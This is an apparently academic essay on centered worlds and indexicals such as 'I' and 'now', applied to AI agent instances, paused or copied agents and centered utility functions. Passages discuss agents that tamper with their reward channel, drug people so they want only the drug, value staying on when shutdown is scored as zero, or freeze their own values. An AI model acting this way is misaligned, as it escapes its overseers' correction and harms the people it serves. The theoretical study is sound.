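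Lewis describes a similar case with two amnesiacs, one lost at Stanford and one in the Widener Library at Harvard. Lingens has worked out that he is one of the two. The way out is down at Stanford and up at Widener. Lewis counts eight possibilities, because Lingens may be either man and each man may go up or down. But these involve only four kinds of world, since which man Lingens is makes no difference to what the world is like. The same world can contain both a good outcome for Lingens and a bad one, about 3,000 miles apart. A theory of rational choice therefore has to assign probabilities and values to centered worlds, or to possible individuals, instead of whole worlds. Lewis thinks that very little else in the theory has to change.

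Liao (2012), in *What Are Centered Worlds?*, shows that it is surprisingly hard to say what a center is, which we have so far assumed to be A and B. Quine's version uses a point in space and time. Liao imagines a conscious ghost who occupies the same place as Perry at the moment when Perry realizes he is the messy shopper. Quine's version gives them the same center, although only Perry is making a mess. The version that philosophers usually attribute to Lewis uses a person and a time. But suppose an older Perry travels back to that moment and stands somewhere else. This version gives both Perrys the same center, although only the younger one is making a mess. Combining person, place and time still doesn't distinguish a ghost from his older self who travels back in time to the place he already occupies.

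Such cases can arise in ordinary software because one chip can serve several instances at the same time, so place and time may not distinguish them. If we put the model in the center instead of the instance, A and B would be one individual in two places, like the young and old Perry. For the notice about finishing or stopping, i has to be the instance.

Liao argues that any incomplete list of features will face a counterexample of this kind, and considers two ways to avoid such counterexamples. We could identify a center by an exhaustive list of an individual's features, or we could accept that nothing further explains which center is which and use persons, places and times only as convenient labels. Liao finds the second option more attractive and thinks it was probably Lewis's own view. It leaves centers somewhat mysterious, but Liao argues that we should expect this, because learning who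 one is goes beyond learning what features somebody has. The choice matters if two individuals can share all their features.

### When no description is unique

Imagine a world whose two halves are exact mirror images, with a woman in one half and her twin in the other. Any objective description that fits one of them fits the other as well, so there is no D₁ that fits only her. Nietzsche's idea of eternal recurrence creates the same problem for "now". If history repeats in indistinguishable cycles, with no first or last one, every D₂ that fits this moment also fits a moment in each of the other cycles. (If there were a first cycle, we could tell the moments apart by counting from the beginning.)

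Chalmers replies that a shared description is enough in such a world, provided it is maximally specific. It has to imply everything that neutral terms can truly say about the subject. We can then replace the earlier derivation with this one:

1. I am one of the things that are D₁.
2. Everything that is D₁ is F.
3. So I am F.

For any neutral F, if the woman is F, then D₁ implies that she is F, and the second line is true. Russell's theorem allowed readers to learn anything true of all of them from an objective description. Twins in a mirror world have everything in common, so neither needs more than this.

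If the woman wonders which half she is in, she can't be wondering whether it is the half with the taller mountain, because neither half has one. "I am in my own half" is true for both twins. Chalmers concludes that no sentence is true at one of the two centers and false at the other, so they correspond to a single scenario. There are therefore slightly more centered worlds than scenarios, which we can correct by grouping the centers that agree on every sentence and treating each group as one scenario.

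The individual centers still matter for reference, because "I" refers to a different twin at each center, and "my mirror twin" refers to the other one. Chalmers handles this by letting such terms refer through labels for whoever is at the center. Someone who believes in haecceities may therefore say that the woman doesn't know which twin she is, though it is hard to see how she could use that knowledge, since her twin does and undergoes everything she does.

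The description "an instance of this model with these inputs" is not enough to locate A or B. It would be enough only if the whole world were symmetric, as it is for the twins, and Dublin is not a mirror image of Singapore. Moving the instances to identical rooms would not make the world symmetric if people later treat them differently, because the base describes all times. Suppose a technician will shut A down at one o'clock and leave B running. At noon, the two have the same weights and inputs, so they share a description, S.

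- "Everything that is S has these weights" is true, so each instance can infer "I have these weights".
- "Everything that is S will stop running at one" is false, because B is S and will keep running.
- "Everything that is S will keep running after one" is also false, because of A.

So S doesn't settle "I will stop running at one", which is true for A and false for B. S is not maximally specific, and Chalmers' reply does not apply to it. A's base has to include "I am" followed by a description that fits only A, such as "the instance that the technician shuts down at one o'clock".

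A shared description would be enough only if everything else also came in matching pairs, including the technician and the shutdown. Even if our own history repeats forever, A and B differ within each cycle, so A would need a description that fits its counterparts in other cycles but not B or B's counterparts. Chalmers' reply seems right about symmetric worlds, but ordinary AI agents still need a truth about which instance they are.

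Scrutability concerns only what a reasoner can conclude given the base, so it does not guarantee that an agent can find out this truth. At noon, A has no evidence that B doesn't also have, so it cannot work out that it is the Dublin instance, however long it reasons. To find out, it needs an input that B does not get, such as a reading from a thermometer in the Dublin building.

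## Are "I" and "now" enough?

If A does get a reading from a thermometer, it has to think something like "this reading comes from Dublin", which contains another indexical, "this". English has many more, such as "here", "you", "today" and "actual". If each of them needed its own truths, the indexical part of the base would keep growing. Most of them don't, because we can define them:

- "Here" is the place where I am now.
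- "Today" is the day that includes now.
- "You" is the person I am addressing now.
- "Actual" applies to whatever is part of the world I am in.

Chalmers's *Glossary (for Constructing the World)* lists only "I", "now", and "this" (when it refers to an experience) as primitive indexicals. A reasoner who knows who it is and what time it is can work out the others, such as "here" and "you", from the objective description, which includes where that individual is at that time and whom it is talking to.

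Ball points out in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts* that with a little ingenuity we can also construct cases like that of the two gods for "here". That doesn't make "here" primitive, because an indexical other than "I" and "now" is primitive only if the god still has a question once he knows who he is and what time it is.

*A Here-Now Theory of Indexicality* (Plumer, 1993) starts from "here" and "now" rather than "I" and "now", and explains other indexicals by relating things to the place and time these two words would pick out. This works poorly for software because instances that share a chip also share their "here" and "now". "Here" is also ambiguous for an agent that runs in one city and heats a house in another, but the definition works once we decide which place "here" means.

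Perry's *Indexicals and Demonstratives* gives the rule that "you" refers to the person addressed. But someone can tell two people "you wait here and you come with me". Both are being addressed, and which person each "you" refers to depends on whom the speaker has in mind, as with "that one". Lewis thought that other possible worlds are as real as ours and that "actual" works like "here", while many other philosophers think that only one world is actual in any sense. The base is the same on either view, because supposing that P, Q and T are true already involves supposing that they describe the actual world.

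### Two tubes and two red dots

"This" and "that" are harder to define. Schwarz's *Austin and Chalmers on two tubes cases* retells an example by the philosopher David Austin. Smith, the subject of a psychological experiment, faces a screen with two eye holes, each leading to a tube. He has learned to focus his eyes independently. With his left eye he sees a red dot, which he calls "this", and with his right eye he sees a matching red dot, which he calls "that". They are the same dot, but Smith can't tell how the tubes and his eyes are angled, so he wonders whether this is that.

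Smith's question doesn't yet show that a center needs more than a person and a time. The tubes point at one dot in some possible worlds and at two in others, so he could learn from an objective description whether the dot he sees with his left eye is the one he sees with his right. To show that a center needs more, we have to give the subject all the objective information and see whether a question remains.

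*Frege's puzzle and the objects of credence* (Chalmers 2011) describes a man called Fred who looks down two tubes and seems to see two red balls, one with each eye. In fact, one ball is red and the other is orange. Fred knows this and every other objective truth, and he knows who he is and what time it is. He attends to both balls at once and wonders whether that one is red and that one orange. Chalmers thinks Fred can't work this out and should give the possibility a probability of 0.5.

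Call the experience caused by the red ball e₁ and the one caused by the orange ball e₂. Fred wants to know which of them is *this* experience. He has both at the same time, so the world, the individual and the time are the same whichever answer is right. Both answers therefore correspond to the same centered world, (w, Fred, t), which can't represent the difference between them.

Chalmers therefore allows a center to mark experiences too, one for each "this" or "that" the subject uses to think about an experience (a phenomenal demonstrative). The base then includes sentences of the form "This experience is D₃", where D₃ is an objective description that fits only the marked experience. If Fred learns "this experience is the one caused by the red ball", he can infer that the ball he is thinking of is red.

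A truth of this kind belongs in I even though it is about an experience. Chalmers (2004), in *Imagination, Indexicality, and Intensions*, observes that indexical ignorance disappears from an objective viewpoint. An onlooker who knows every objective truth about Fred knows that e₁ comes from the red ball and e₂ from the orange one, and has nothing left to find out. But a complete physical description, even with arrows pointing to Fred's brain states, would not remove ignorance of what it is like to see red, so that information belongs in Q.

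Schwarz doubts that Fred's case is coherent. Since Fred knows everything about himself, he knows whether the ball he sees with his left eye is the orange one. If one image seems to him to be on the left, he can tell which ball it shows. If he can't distinguish the images by any feature, including which one he attended to first, Schwarz doesn't see what would make his first "that" refer to one ball and not the other. Similarly, suppose all we know is that two people are in a room, and we decide to call them "a" and "b". When one leaves, it makes no sense to wonder whether it was a or b.

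In the comments on Schwarz's post, Chalmers replies that "left" and "right" depend on demonstratives for two directions that no description distinguishes. He suggests a purer case, in which the subject has a symmetrical brain and the universe is symmetrical except for the two balls and her perception of them. She can tell that there are two balls and think about each one separately. When she thinks "that is red" about each, one thought is true and the other false, and she can reasonably wonder which is which.

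Schwarz is then willing to grant that a mind could work this way, but asks what difference the extra uncertainty could make to rational choice. If the subject found one thought more probable than the other, this would break the symmetry, and she could use her knowledge of the world to work out which ball the more probable thought is about. So she has to give each thought exactly 0.5, and we can fill in these numbers without adding anything to the center. Chalmers answers that a subject who gives each thought 0.5 is still uncertain, even though she is certain of everything else. If she wanted a red ball and this uncertainty were resolved, she would confidently reach out with one hand or the other.

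Schwarz may well be right that a theory of choice can do without marked experiences. But scrutability requires that an ideal reasoner can work out every truth from the base, and a reasoner whose credence stays at 0.5 has not worked out the answer. If Fred's case or the symmetrical one is possible, Chalmers needs the third indexical. It will rarely be needed in practice, because people can nearly always find some difference between two of their experiences.

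### Inputs without experiences

An agent that has no experiences can't have phenomenal demonstratives, since there is nothing for them to refer to. Chalmers and Schwarz don't discuss what such an agent would use instead, but it could face a problem like Fred's. Suppose the thermometers in Ana's bedroom and hall both send her instance a reading of 17 degrees at the same moment. The instance knows who it is, what time it is and how the house is wired. If the readings arrive without labels or any order, it still can't tell whether this reading comes from the bedroom, so it needs some way to single out its own inputs.

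Schwarz's work on perception suggests one. Schwarz (2018), in *Imaginary Foundations*, designs an imaginary robot that looks for objects such as mushrooms or tennis balls. A signal from its visual sensor never settles what is out there, because a small cube nearby can cause the same signal as a larger cube further away. The robot should therefore combine each signal S with what it already believes. For any hypothesis H, its new probability is its old probability for H given S:

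P_new(H) = P_old(H | S)

This requires the robot to have probabilities for S, but not to understand the electrochemistry of its sensors. S can be a bare tag, such as "A" or "B", that the robot becomes certain of when the signal arrives. If engineers installed sensors with different electrical outputs, they would have to change which signal goes with which tag, but perhaps not what the robot believes. Schwarz (2019) says in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* that the standard solution in artificial intelligence is similar. Designers add "sensor variables" to a system's model of the world, and incoming signals set their values. Neither approach requires the system to have experiences.

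Discussing Fred, Schwarz finds it a bit odd that a mind would tell its sensations apart by brute tags, but software does this routinely. If the bedroom reading always arrives in a variable called "A", Ana's instance can learn "the reading in A comes from the bedroom" and use it. The tag has to come with the reading when the instance receives it, so a label on the company's wiring plan isn't enough. In this respect the tag is like Millikan's "JP", a name that gives a creature information about itself only because of the role the name plays in the creature's thinking.

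So an engineer can solve Fred's problem for an AI agent by labeling its inputs. But the labels don't replace "I". The Dublin and Singapore instances could both have a variable called "A", and "the reading in A" would refer to a different reading for each.

### "Now is now" in a fake time machine

Rinner (2025), in *Indexicals*, argues that centered worlds don't even handle "now" correctly. Mary, an ideal reasoner, is sitting in a fake time machine that she believes is real. She says "Now", presses the start button, sees that nothing happens, and finishes her sentence with "is now". People often use "now" for a fairly long period, as in "Now it is raining in Stockholm". Mary does the same, so both of her uses refer to the same period and her sentence is true. The argument then goes as follows:

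1. In every centered world, "now" picks out the marked time, so Mary's two uses of the word have the same primary intension.
2. The primary intension of a sentence depends on those of its parts, so "Now is now" is true in every scenario.
3. On Chalmers' account, a sentence that is true in every scenario is a priori.
4. But Mary can't rule out by reasoning alone that her sentence is false, since the machine might have worked and taken her to another time between the two words.
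5. If an ideal reasoner can't rule out by reasoning alone that a sentence is false, it is not a priori. So Mary's sentence is not a priori, which contradicts the account.

A fake teleporter creates the same problem for "here". Rinner adds that the problem would largely remain even if reasoning alone could show that time travel is impossible, because Mary would need some difficult reasoning to show it, whereas the account makes "Now is now" trivial.

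Treating Mary's two uses of "now" as referring to slightly different moments would make her sentence false, but it ignores the longer periods that people use "now" for. It also doesn't help with the teleporter, where Mary says "here" twice in the same place. And a false "Now is now" would be just as bad for an account on which the sentence is always true.

Another repair puts two times in the center, one for each use of "now". Each use then refers to a period around its own time. If the time machine is fake, the two periods are the same, but in some other scenarios they differ, so the sentence is not a priori. Rinner replies with a case in which two speakers say "now" at the same moment, one while pressing the button of a fake time machine. A listener can't know by reasoning alone that they mean the same time, although there is only one time of utterance.

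This reply seems weak. The account never implied that a listener could tell by reasoning alone whether two speakers refer to the same thing, as the case of "I" shows. Rinner has a better objection, which applies both to this repair and to one that puts the same time in the center twice and lets the two copies differ in other scenarios. The center is supposed to specify the current time, so both of Mary's uses of "now" should pick out whichever marked time serves that purpose.

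Chalmers suggested a different answer in personal communication with Rinner. By the time Mary finishes her sentence, her first "now" is in the past, so her discovery is better put as "Now is then", which nobody expects to be a priori. This answer also fits the philosopher Simon Prosser's observation that present times become past and that our thoughts stay coherent only because we keep track of such changes.

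Rinner finds it unclear what it means to re-evaluate a word after someone has said it, and whether the sentence's meaning would still depend on the meanings of its parts. He also thinks the problem would arise for anyone who says "Now is now". They would have to rule out being in a real time machine, so the sentence would typically express "Now is then". That would have to be its conventional meaning, but the simple rule for "now" doesn't give it that meaning.

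Chalmers' answer seems right about Mary, though it limits the rule. A center marks one time, so it suits a thought that someone has all at once. Someone who attends to the present moment and thinks that this moment is identical to itself doesn't have to keep track of anything, so there is no obvious reason to deny that the thought is a priori. A spoken sentence takes longer, and its speaker relies on not having jumped to another time halfway through. Chalmers can therefore keep the rule for "now", but he can't apply it to every spoken sentence as if no time passed between the words.

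Mary's case doesn't require adding another truth to the scrutability base. The objective description records when she began her sentence, what period she meant by "now", and that the machine did nothing. If she also knows who she is and what time it is now, she can work out that the time she meant then is the time she means now. Rinner's case is a problem for Chalmers' theory of meaning and for what he counts as a priori, but it doesn't show that a base with "I" and "now" leaves Mary's question unanswered.

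### An agent paused in mid-thought

An AI agent can easily end up in something like an actual time machine, though Rinner doesn't discuss software. An operator can save the agent's state, stop it, and later restart it from exactly that state. For the agent, this is like a jump into the future between two steps of its reasoning.

Suppose Ben's instance reads his thermometer at nine in the morning and writes in its notes, "The house is at 17 degrees now." The company then pauses the instance and restarts it at nine in the evening, when the house is at 20 degrees. The instance continues, "The house should be above 18 degrees now, so I should turn the heating on." This would be good reasoning if "now" referred to the same time throughout. The instance can't discover the mistake by checking its notes, because they would be the same if it had never been paused.

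By reading the thermometer again, the agent could correct the temperature but not learn how long the pause was. As Schwarz notes, photoreceptors respond to light in the same way at any time, so someone who has lost track of time can't find out what time it is by looking at a wall. The agent needs an input that changes with time in a known way, such as a clock. Writing dates in the notes instead of "now" also helps. A note such as "The house was at 17 degrees at nine in the morning", with the date added, is still true after the pause, so the agent only has to find out the current time.

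Even a clock doesn't remove the risk completely, because the pause could come after the agent reads the clock and before it acts. Checking again has the same problem, since a pause could follow that check too. Designers can reduce the risk by having the software that restarts the agent add a notice about the pause. They can also have the agent put the time of its last thermometer reading on each command, and program the boiler to ignore commands based on an old reading.

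## Which parts of a goal depend on who and when the agent is?

The heating agent's goal was "keep my operator's house above 18 degrees from now on". To find which parts depend on the center, we can hold the world fixed, move the center to another individual or time, and see whether the words refer to something else. Moving the center from Ana's instance to Ben's changes who "my operator" refers to, and moving it from morning to evening changes the time "now" refers to. Neither move changes what "18 degrees" refers to.

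We can apply this test to whole goals. AI researchers often represent a goal as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes that better satisfy the goal. If the outcomes are possible worlds, the function has the form U(w) and the goal is impersonal. If they are centered worlds, the function has the form U(w, i, t), and the goal is centered if the number differs between individuals or times in the same world. We can also write an impersonal goal as U(w, i, t), using a function that ignores i and t.

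### Rewards, water and diamonds

Some goals are explicitly indexical. "Maximize my reward" and "obey the person instructing me now" contain "my", "me" and "now", so they require different things of different instances or at different times.

Other goals look impersonal but may contain a hidden indexical. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and lakes is XYZ instead of H₂O. Chalmers, in *The Nature of Narrow Content*, describes Oscar on Earth and Twin Oscar on Twin Earth, who are exactly alike on the inside. Oscar's belief that water is wet is about H₂O, and Twin Oscar's corresponding belief is about XYZ. Their desires differ in the same way, so if both want a glass of water, only H₂O will give Oscar what he wants. The course notes *Indexicality and Rigidity* quote Putnam's explanation that water is stuff that "bears a certain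 similarity relation to the water around here", and on this account the word "water" includes an unstated "here".

According to *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (Chalmers and Jackson 2001), if the universe contains both an H₂O planet and an XYZ planet, P, Q and T leave open which is ours, and so whether water is H₂O or XYZ. Adding "I am D₁", where D₁ fits only someone on the H₂O planet, settles it. So "water is H₂O" arguably follows from PQTI but not from PQT.

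Whether readers need to know who they are to work out that water is H₂O depends partly on what the universe is like and partly on the theory of meaning. If the liquid around every possible reader is H₂O, they can all work this out without knowing who they are, just as the heating instances could infer that their houses had gas boilers. Nimtz (2002) reports that two-dimensionalists, who hold theories like Chalmers', think they have to model "water" on words like "I", "here" and "now".

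"Humans" plausibly works like "water", in that what it refers to depends on the speaker's surroundings. If look-alikes had evolved separately on a distant planet, an agent here with the goal "protect humans" should presumably protect the kind of being that lives around it, while an agent there with the same weights should protect the look-alikes. This hidden indexical will cause no trouble as long as there is only one kind of being the word could refer to, though a simulation might introduce a second.

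We also have to say which surroundings "around here" refers to. Suppose engineers on Earth train a robot to fill tanks with water, then ship it to Twin Earth. If "around here" means wherever the robot is, its goal switches from H₂O to XYZ when it lands. If it means the place where the robot or its trainers learned the word "water", the robot should keep looking for H₂O, and it won't find any. The second reading seems closer to how people use "water". If Oscar flew to Twin Earth, his word "water" wouldn't refer to XYZ as soon as he landed, although his "here" would immediately refer to Twin Earth.

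Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses making diamonds as an example of a goal that is meant to be as crisp as possible. The more carbon atoms there are covalently bonded to four others, the better the agent has done. The number of such atoms in a world is the same whoever counts them, so this looks like a goal of the form U(w). Arbital uses the example to show that an impersonal goal can still run into an ontological crisis, since we may not know what our universe is fundamentally made of.

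Even the word "carbon" may have an indexical element. Chalmers grants that the physical terms in P are arguably natural kind terms, like "water". He suggests replacing them with a description of how the basic elements affect one another and our experiences. We would have to rewrite the diamond goal in the same way to be sure that it is impersonal.

### Who holds the button?

A centered goal and an impersonal one can be hard to tell apart as long as the agent knows who it is. Suppose a lab runs two agents, agent 7 and agent 8, and asks one of them which should hold a button. Agent 7 holds it in world w₁, and agent 8 holds it in w₂. If the lab asks agent 7, and it knows that it is agent 7, the goals "I hold the button" and "agent 7 holds the button" both lead it to choose w₁.

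Now suppose the agent is unsure of its number and gives probability p to being agent 7.

| Goal | Utility of w₁ (agent 7 holds it) | Utility of w₂ (agent 8 holds it) |
|---|---|---|
| "Agent 7 holds the button" | 1 | 0 |
| "I hold the button", if I am agent 7 | 1 | 0 |
| "I hold the button", if I am agent 8 | 0 | 1 |
| "I hold the button", expected utility | p | 1 − p |

If p is 0.3, an agent with the impersonal goal still chooses w₁. An agent with the centered goal chooses w₂, which has an expected utility of 0.7. The centered agent would also give up to 0.3 units of utility to learn its number first, because it could then be certain of getting the button. The impersonal agent would give up nothing, since w₁ is its best choice whichever agent it is.

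But an agent with an impersonal goal may still need to know who it is to act. If the two agents had to reach for the button themselves, this one would have to know whether it was agent 7 before it could decide whether to reach. Similarly, an instance with the goal "Ana's house is above 18 degrees at every hour" has to know whose boiler its commands control.

### Wanting a world without oneself

Goals raise a problem for centered worlds that beliefs seldom do. A believer is in whichever world is actual, so there is always a center from which to judge whether the belief is true. But people also have preferences among worlds they are not in.

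Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, discusses a problem for Lewis's view, on which people desire properties for themselves. A person called Sadsack wishes he did not exist, and worlds without him clearly satisfy his desire. But on the natural account of satisfaction for Lewis's view, a world satisfies a desire only if the person has the desired property there. No world could then satisfy Sadsack's desire, because nothing can have a property in a world without existing in it.

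The problem also arises for impersonal desires. Turner wishes for world peace, which for Lewis means desiring the property of living in a world at peace. Turner lacks this property in any world that doesn't contain him, whether that world is peaceful or at war. The theory therefore implies that his wish gives him no reason to favor a peaceful world without him over a world at war without him.

Turner points out that beliefs can have this problem too, for example if someone is convinced by clever arguments that he does not exist. Such beliefs are rare, but a utility function must assign a value to every outcome the agent might have to compare, including outcomes in which the agent does not exist.

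To solve the problem, Turner uses the philosopher Kit Fine's distinction between judging a world from inside and from outside. We combine the person with the desired property to get a proposition, then ask whether it is true of a possible world, as judged from ours. Combining Sadsack with non-existence gives "Sadsack doesn't exist", which is true of every world without him. Combining Turner, or anyone else, with the property Turner desires gives "there is world peace".

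A critic might object that the first combination requires Sadsack to *have* the property of non-existence, which is impossible in a world where he is absent. Turner replies that the object of a desire could be a function that takes each person to the right proposition, instead of a property. This is easy to accept for a utility function, because U(w, i, t) is already a function and we can define it for worlds that don't contain i.

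We still have to decide what value the goal should have in worlds where the agent doesn't exist. In one such world, the heating company never started Ana's instance, and an old thermostat keeps her house warm. Turner's method turns "my operator's house is warm" into "this instance's operator has a warm house", which is not true in that world because the instance has no operator there. If the developers want the agent to value Ana's warm house anyway, the goal has to refer to whoever the operator is in the actual world, namely Ana, and depend on whether her house is warm in the other worlds.

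Shutting an agent down later doesn't raise the problem in this form, since the agent exists when it chooses. But suppose the agent scores each moment separately and adds up the scores, as agents that maximize rewards do. After the shutdown there is no center to score, so the designers have to pick a number for the missing moments. If they pick zero, the agent can never lose by staying on when its other scores lie between 0 and 1, and can never gain by staying on when they lie between −1 and 0.

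### From four squares to five

Which individual the agent is also matters when it replaces its model of the world. A utility function over the states of the old model has no values for the states of the new one. De Blanc solves this with a function φ that takes each new state s to old states. Since a new state may not match any single old one, φ gives a probability to each old state r. The new utility is the expected value of the old one:

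U_new(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U_old(r), summed over the old states r.

To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, φ and a second one ψ in the other direction, that let each model simulate the other:

1. Take a state of the new model and translate it into the old model with φ.
2. Use the old model to predict what some action will lead to.
3. Translate the result back with ψ, and compare it with what the new model predicts directly.

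He also does this in the other direction and checks that the two models predict similar sensor readings. He measures the size of each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. A program then searches for the maps that minimize the total mismatch.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. This is the best result from ten runs of the program:

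| New square | Old square it corresponds to | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about ½ each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent should still stand at the right end, as expected. If its goal had been old square 3, new square 4 would have a utility of 1 and new square 3 a utility of about ½. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models.

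The states in this example are the agent's own positions. De Blanc also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, so neither model has to identify which thing in the corridor is the agent, though a more objective model would. Suppose the next model covers two identical corridors, one in Dublin and one in Singapore, with an identical robot in each. Each state specifies both robots' positions, so there are 25 states. One candidate for φ uses the Dublin robot's position, and another uses the Singapore robot's. If the Dublin robot is at the right end of its corridor and the Singapore robot is at the left end of its own, the first candidate gives this state a utility of 1 and the second gives it 0.

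De Blanc's criterion doesn't favor either candidate. It compares predictions of the agent's sensor readings, but the new model contains two sets of readings and doesn't specify which the agent receives. The first candidate fits if the agent is the Dublin robot, and the second fits equally well if it is the Singapore robot. De Blanc also requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on how we label their states, and swapping the two robots doesn't change that structure.

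So a centered goal needs a translation from new centered worlds to old ones, and the agent has to know which new center is its own, including the time. De Blanc leaves open what to do if the two models divide time into steps of different lengths. An agent whose goal contains "now" would have to find the present step in the new model.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) suggests another way to connect a goal with a learned model, by defining the goal with specifications that will match objects in the model. This could work for diamonds. But a specification for "my operator" might match both Ana and Ben, and the agent would again need to know which instance it is.

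In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider an agent that stores this information separately, with a "bridging hypothesis" that connects its introspective knowledge of itself to its hypotheses about the universe. Chalmers' "I am D₁" could be such a hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant are unsure this structure is right, partly because they don't imagine that babies learn this way. A robot could test its bridging hypothesis by turning a wheel and checking which robot on the map moves. But if both robots run the same program on the same inputs, both will move, so the test won't tell them apart.

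### Where does selfishness come from?

People manage to have centered goals without a bridging hypothesis that anyone wrote for them. Wei Dai, in *Where do selfish values come from?*, asks how. Each human apparently cares more about himself or herself than about others, but there can't be a description of that particular person in the brain at birth. The post compares three designs for a selfish agent:

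- The agent's utility depends on its own perceptions, as with AIXI.
- Its utility depends on the state of the world, and its designers include a detailed description of the agent in the utility function when they create it.
- Its utility also depends on the state of the world, but changes as it learns. It starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

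A developer could use the second design for an AI agent, for example by writing a serial number into its goal, though it is an open question whether such a description can fully replace "me". Humans can't have started out with this design. The third design resembles how centered worlds represent learning, where each observation rules out some centers. If the Dublin and Singapore instances had this design, each would care about both until one received a thermometer reading that the other did not.

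A commenter on the post uses the analogy of a file offset to explain how a goal can refer to its owner without a description. A file offset is a number that gives the position where some stored data begins. The same offset refers to different data on a computer with different files, but it still refers to the same data if the whole computer is moved. A goal can likewise be a pointer to whichever individual it is located in.

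This seems to explain how selfishness can begin. The goal needs a fixed connection to one body or one set of inputs, and evolution can supply that without any information about who will be born. The connection can also lead to someone other than the agent. Another reader asks about an agent carried in a backpack by the person it cares about, and "my operator" works in much the same way.

Wei Dai's other worry is that selfish agents of the first and third kinds would want to change themselves. The example is counterfactual mugging, in which someone who can reliably predict your choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, an agent would want to be one that pays, because this is worth $4,950 on average. But once it sees tails, an agent of either kind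 counts only what can still happen to it, and refuses. It would therefore do better on average by rewriting itself before the toss. (Some readers doubt that AIXI's choice in this case is clear.) Copying causes a similar problem, since an agent may care equally about both future copies beforehand, while each copy later cares only about itself.

According to Wei Dai, an AI of the third kind would freeze its current values by becoming an agent of the second kind. A human might instead think it was a mistake to let observations change his values, and try to undo the changes. If he went back to before his first observation, he would no longer be selfish. The pointer explains how an agent comes to favor itself but not whether it should continue to, and Wei Dai doesn't know which of the two responses is right.

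### A reward on the agent's own channel

AIXI's goal is the simplest example of a goal that works as a pointer. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a version of AIXI in which each input has two parts, an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its inputs and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs get more weight. It then chooses the action with the highest expected sum of rewards.

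AIXI doesn't need a concept of itself to have the goal "maximize my reward", because its reward is whatever number arrives on its reward channel. But a program that simulated a whole world with many agents would still need extra code to pick out the stream of data that AIXI receives, and that code contains the self-locating information.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like AIXI "dualistic" because such agents stand outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. A real agent is part of its world, and if that world also contains copies of the agent, it no longer has well-defined input and output channels. A physical description of the Dublin and Singapore instances includes two input channels, and "the agent's input" doesn't pick out either one.

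Soares gives an example in which an agent knows what its reward is but still needs to find itself in the world. A box holds ten prizes. The agent can take one, for a reward of 1, or break the box open and take all ten, for a reward of 10, but breaking it open requires a very long calculation. If a thermometer in the box detects too much heat from the agent, the box destroys the prizes. To choose well, the agent has to realize that its own thinking produces heat. A model in which the environment affects the agent only through its inputs cannot represent this.

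The reward channel is also a poor pointer to what the developers want because, as de Blanc objected, the agent may try to manipulate it. Demski and Garrabrant describe a change, proposed by Daniel Dewey, that removes this incentive. If a box issues the rewards, the agent predicts the outcome of each plan and has the box evaluate that outcome now, instead of trying to get a high output from the box later. Since the box has not yet been tampered with, it gives a low score to the outcome of a plan to tamper with it.

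The two agents differ in how their goals depend on time. The first wants a high score from the future box, even if the box has changed, and the second wants outcomes that the box would score highly as it is now. The second goal is safer, but somebody still has to specify which outcomes the box should score highly. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent could reliably identify the "humans" whose values it is supposed to learn. The agent might also give people a drug that makes them want only more of the drug, since that would be easier to provide than what they want today. They say we need "stable pointers to what we value", which would refer to people's values without giving the agent a reason to change them.

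### Learning a goal from someone else

The center matters again when an AI system learns its goals by watching people. One way to do this is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system looks for goals that would explain the behavior it observes. Suppose it notices that people care a great deal about humans. There are at least three goals that would explain this:

- They care about humans in particular.
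- They care about anything with certain features, such as intelligence, and humans have those features.
- They care about "us", meaning whatever group the one who cares belongs to.

In most situations, people would behave the same way whichever of the three goals they had, because each would lead them to care about humans. An AI system with the second goal might care more about other AI systems than about humans, if the AI systems had more of the relevant features. For an AI system with the third goal, "us" would refer to AI systems. One can argue that people most likely have the third goal, since evolution would favor creatures that care about their own kind, and that AI systems with human values would therefore be dangerous.

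This shows that copying a centered goal into another agent can change which outcomes satisfy the goal. But an AI system can learn what someone's goal is without putting itself at the center. Suppose Ana turns up the heating because she wants to be warm. A system that copied this goal with itself at the center would try to warm its own servers. The system should instead use U(w, Ana, t), which keeps Ana at the center and gives a higher value to worlds where she is warm. Likewise, if she wants what is good for "us", "us" refers to her group, not the system's.

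The system still has to find out which goal Ana has. It could look for cases where the three explanations predict different behavior, such as how she treats intelligent animals or what she says she would do if she met intelligent beings from another planet.

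## What happens to a goal about "me" when the agent is copied?

A system that serves Ana's goals can keep her at the center because there is only one of her. An AI agent's own goals are less secure, because its operator can save the agent's complete state and start a second instance from it. Both instances then have the same memories and the same goal about "me". Each copy now has to decide how confident to be that it is one and not the other. It is also unclear whom the goal is about, since "me" used to fit one individual and now there are two candidates. Answering the first question need not answer the second, because a copy can know exactly which one it is and still be unsure whether what happens to the other copy counts as happening to itself.

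### Dr. Evil's duplicate

Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, asks what an agent should believe about who he is when he learns that he has been copied. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth, when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone. The Force has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. The two have indistinguishable experiences, so Dup is reading the same message. If Dup doesn't surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture him. Dr. Evil cares what happens to himself but not what happens to duplicates. Elga argues that he should now think he is equally likely to be Dup or Dr. Evil, and so he should surrender.

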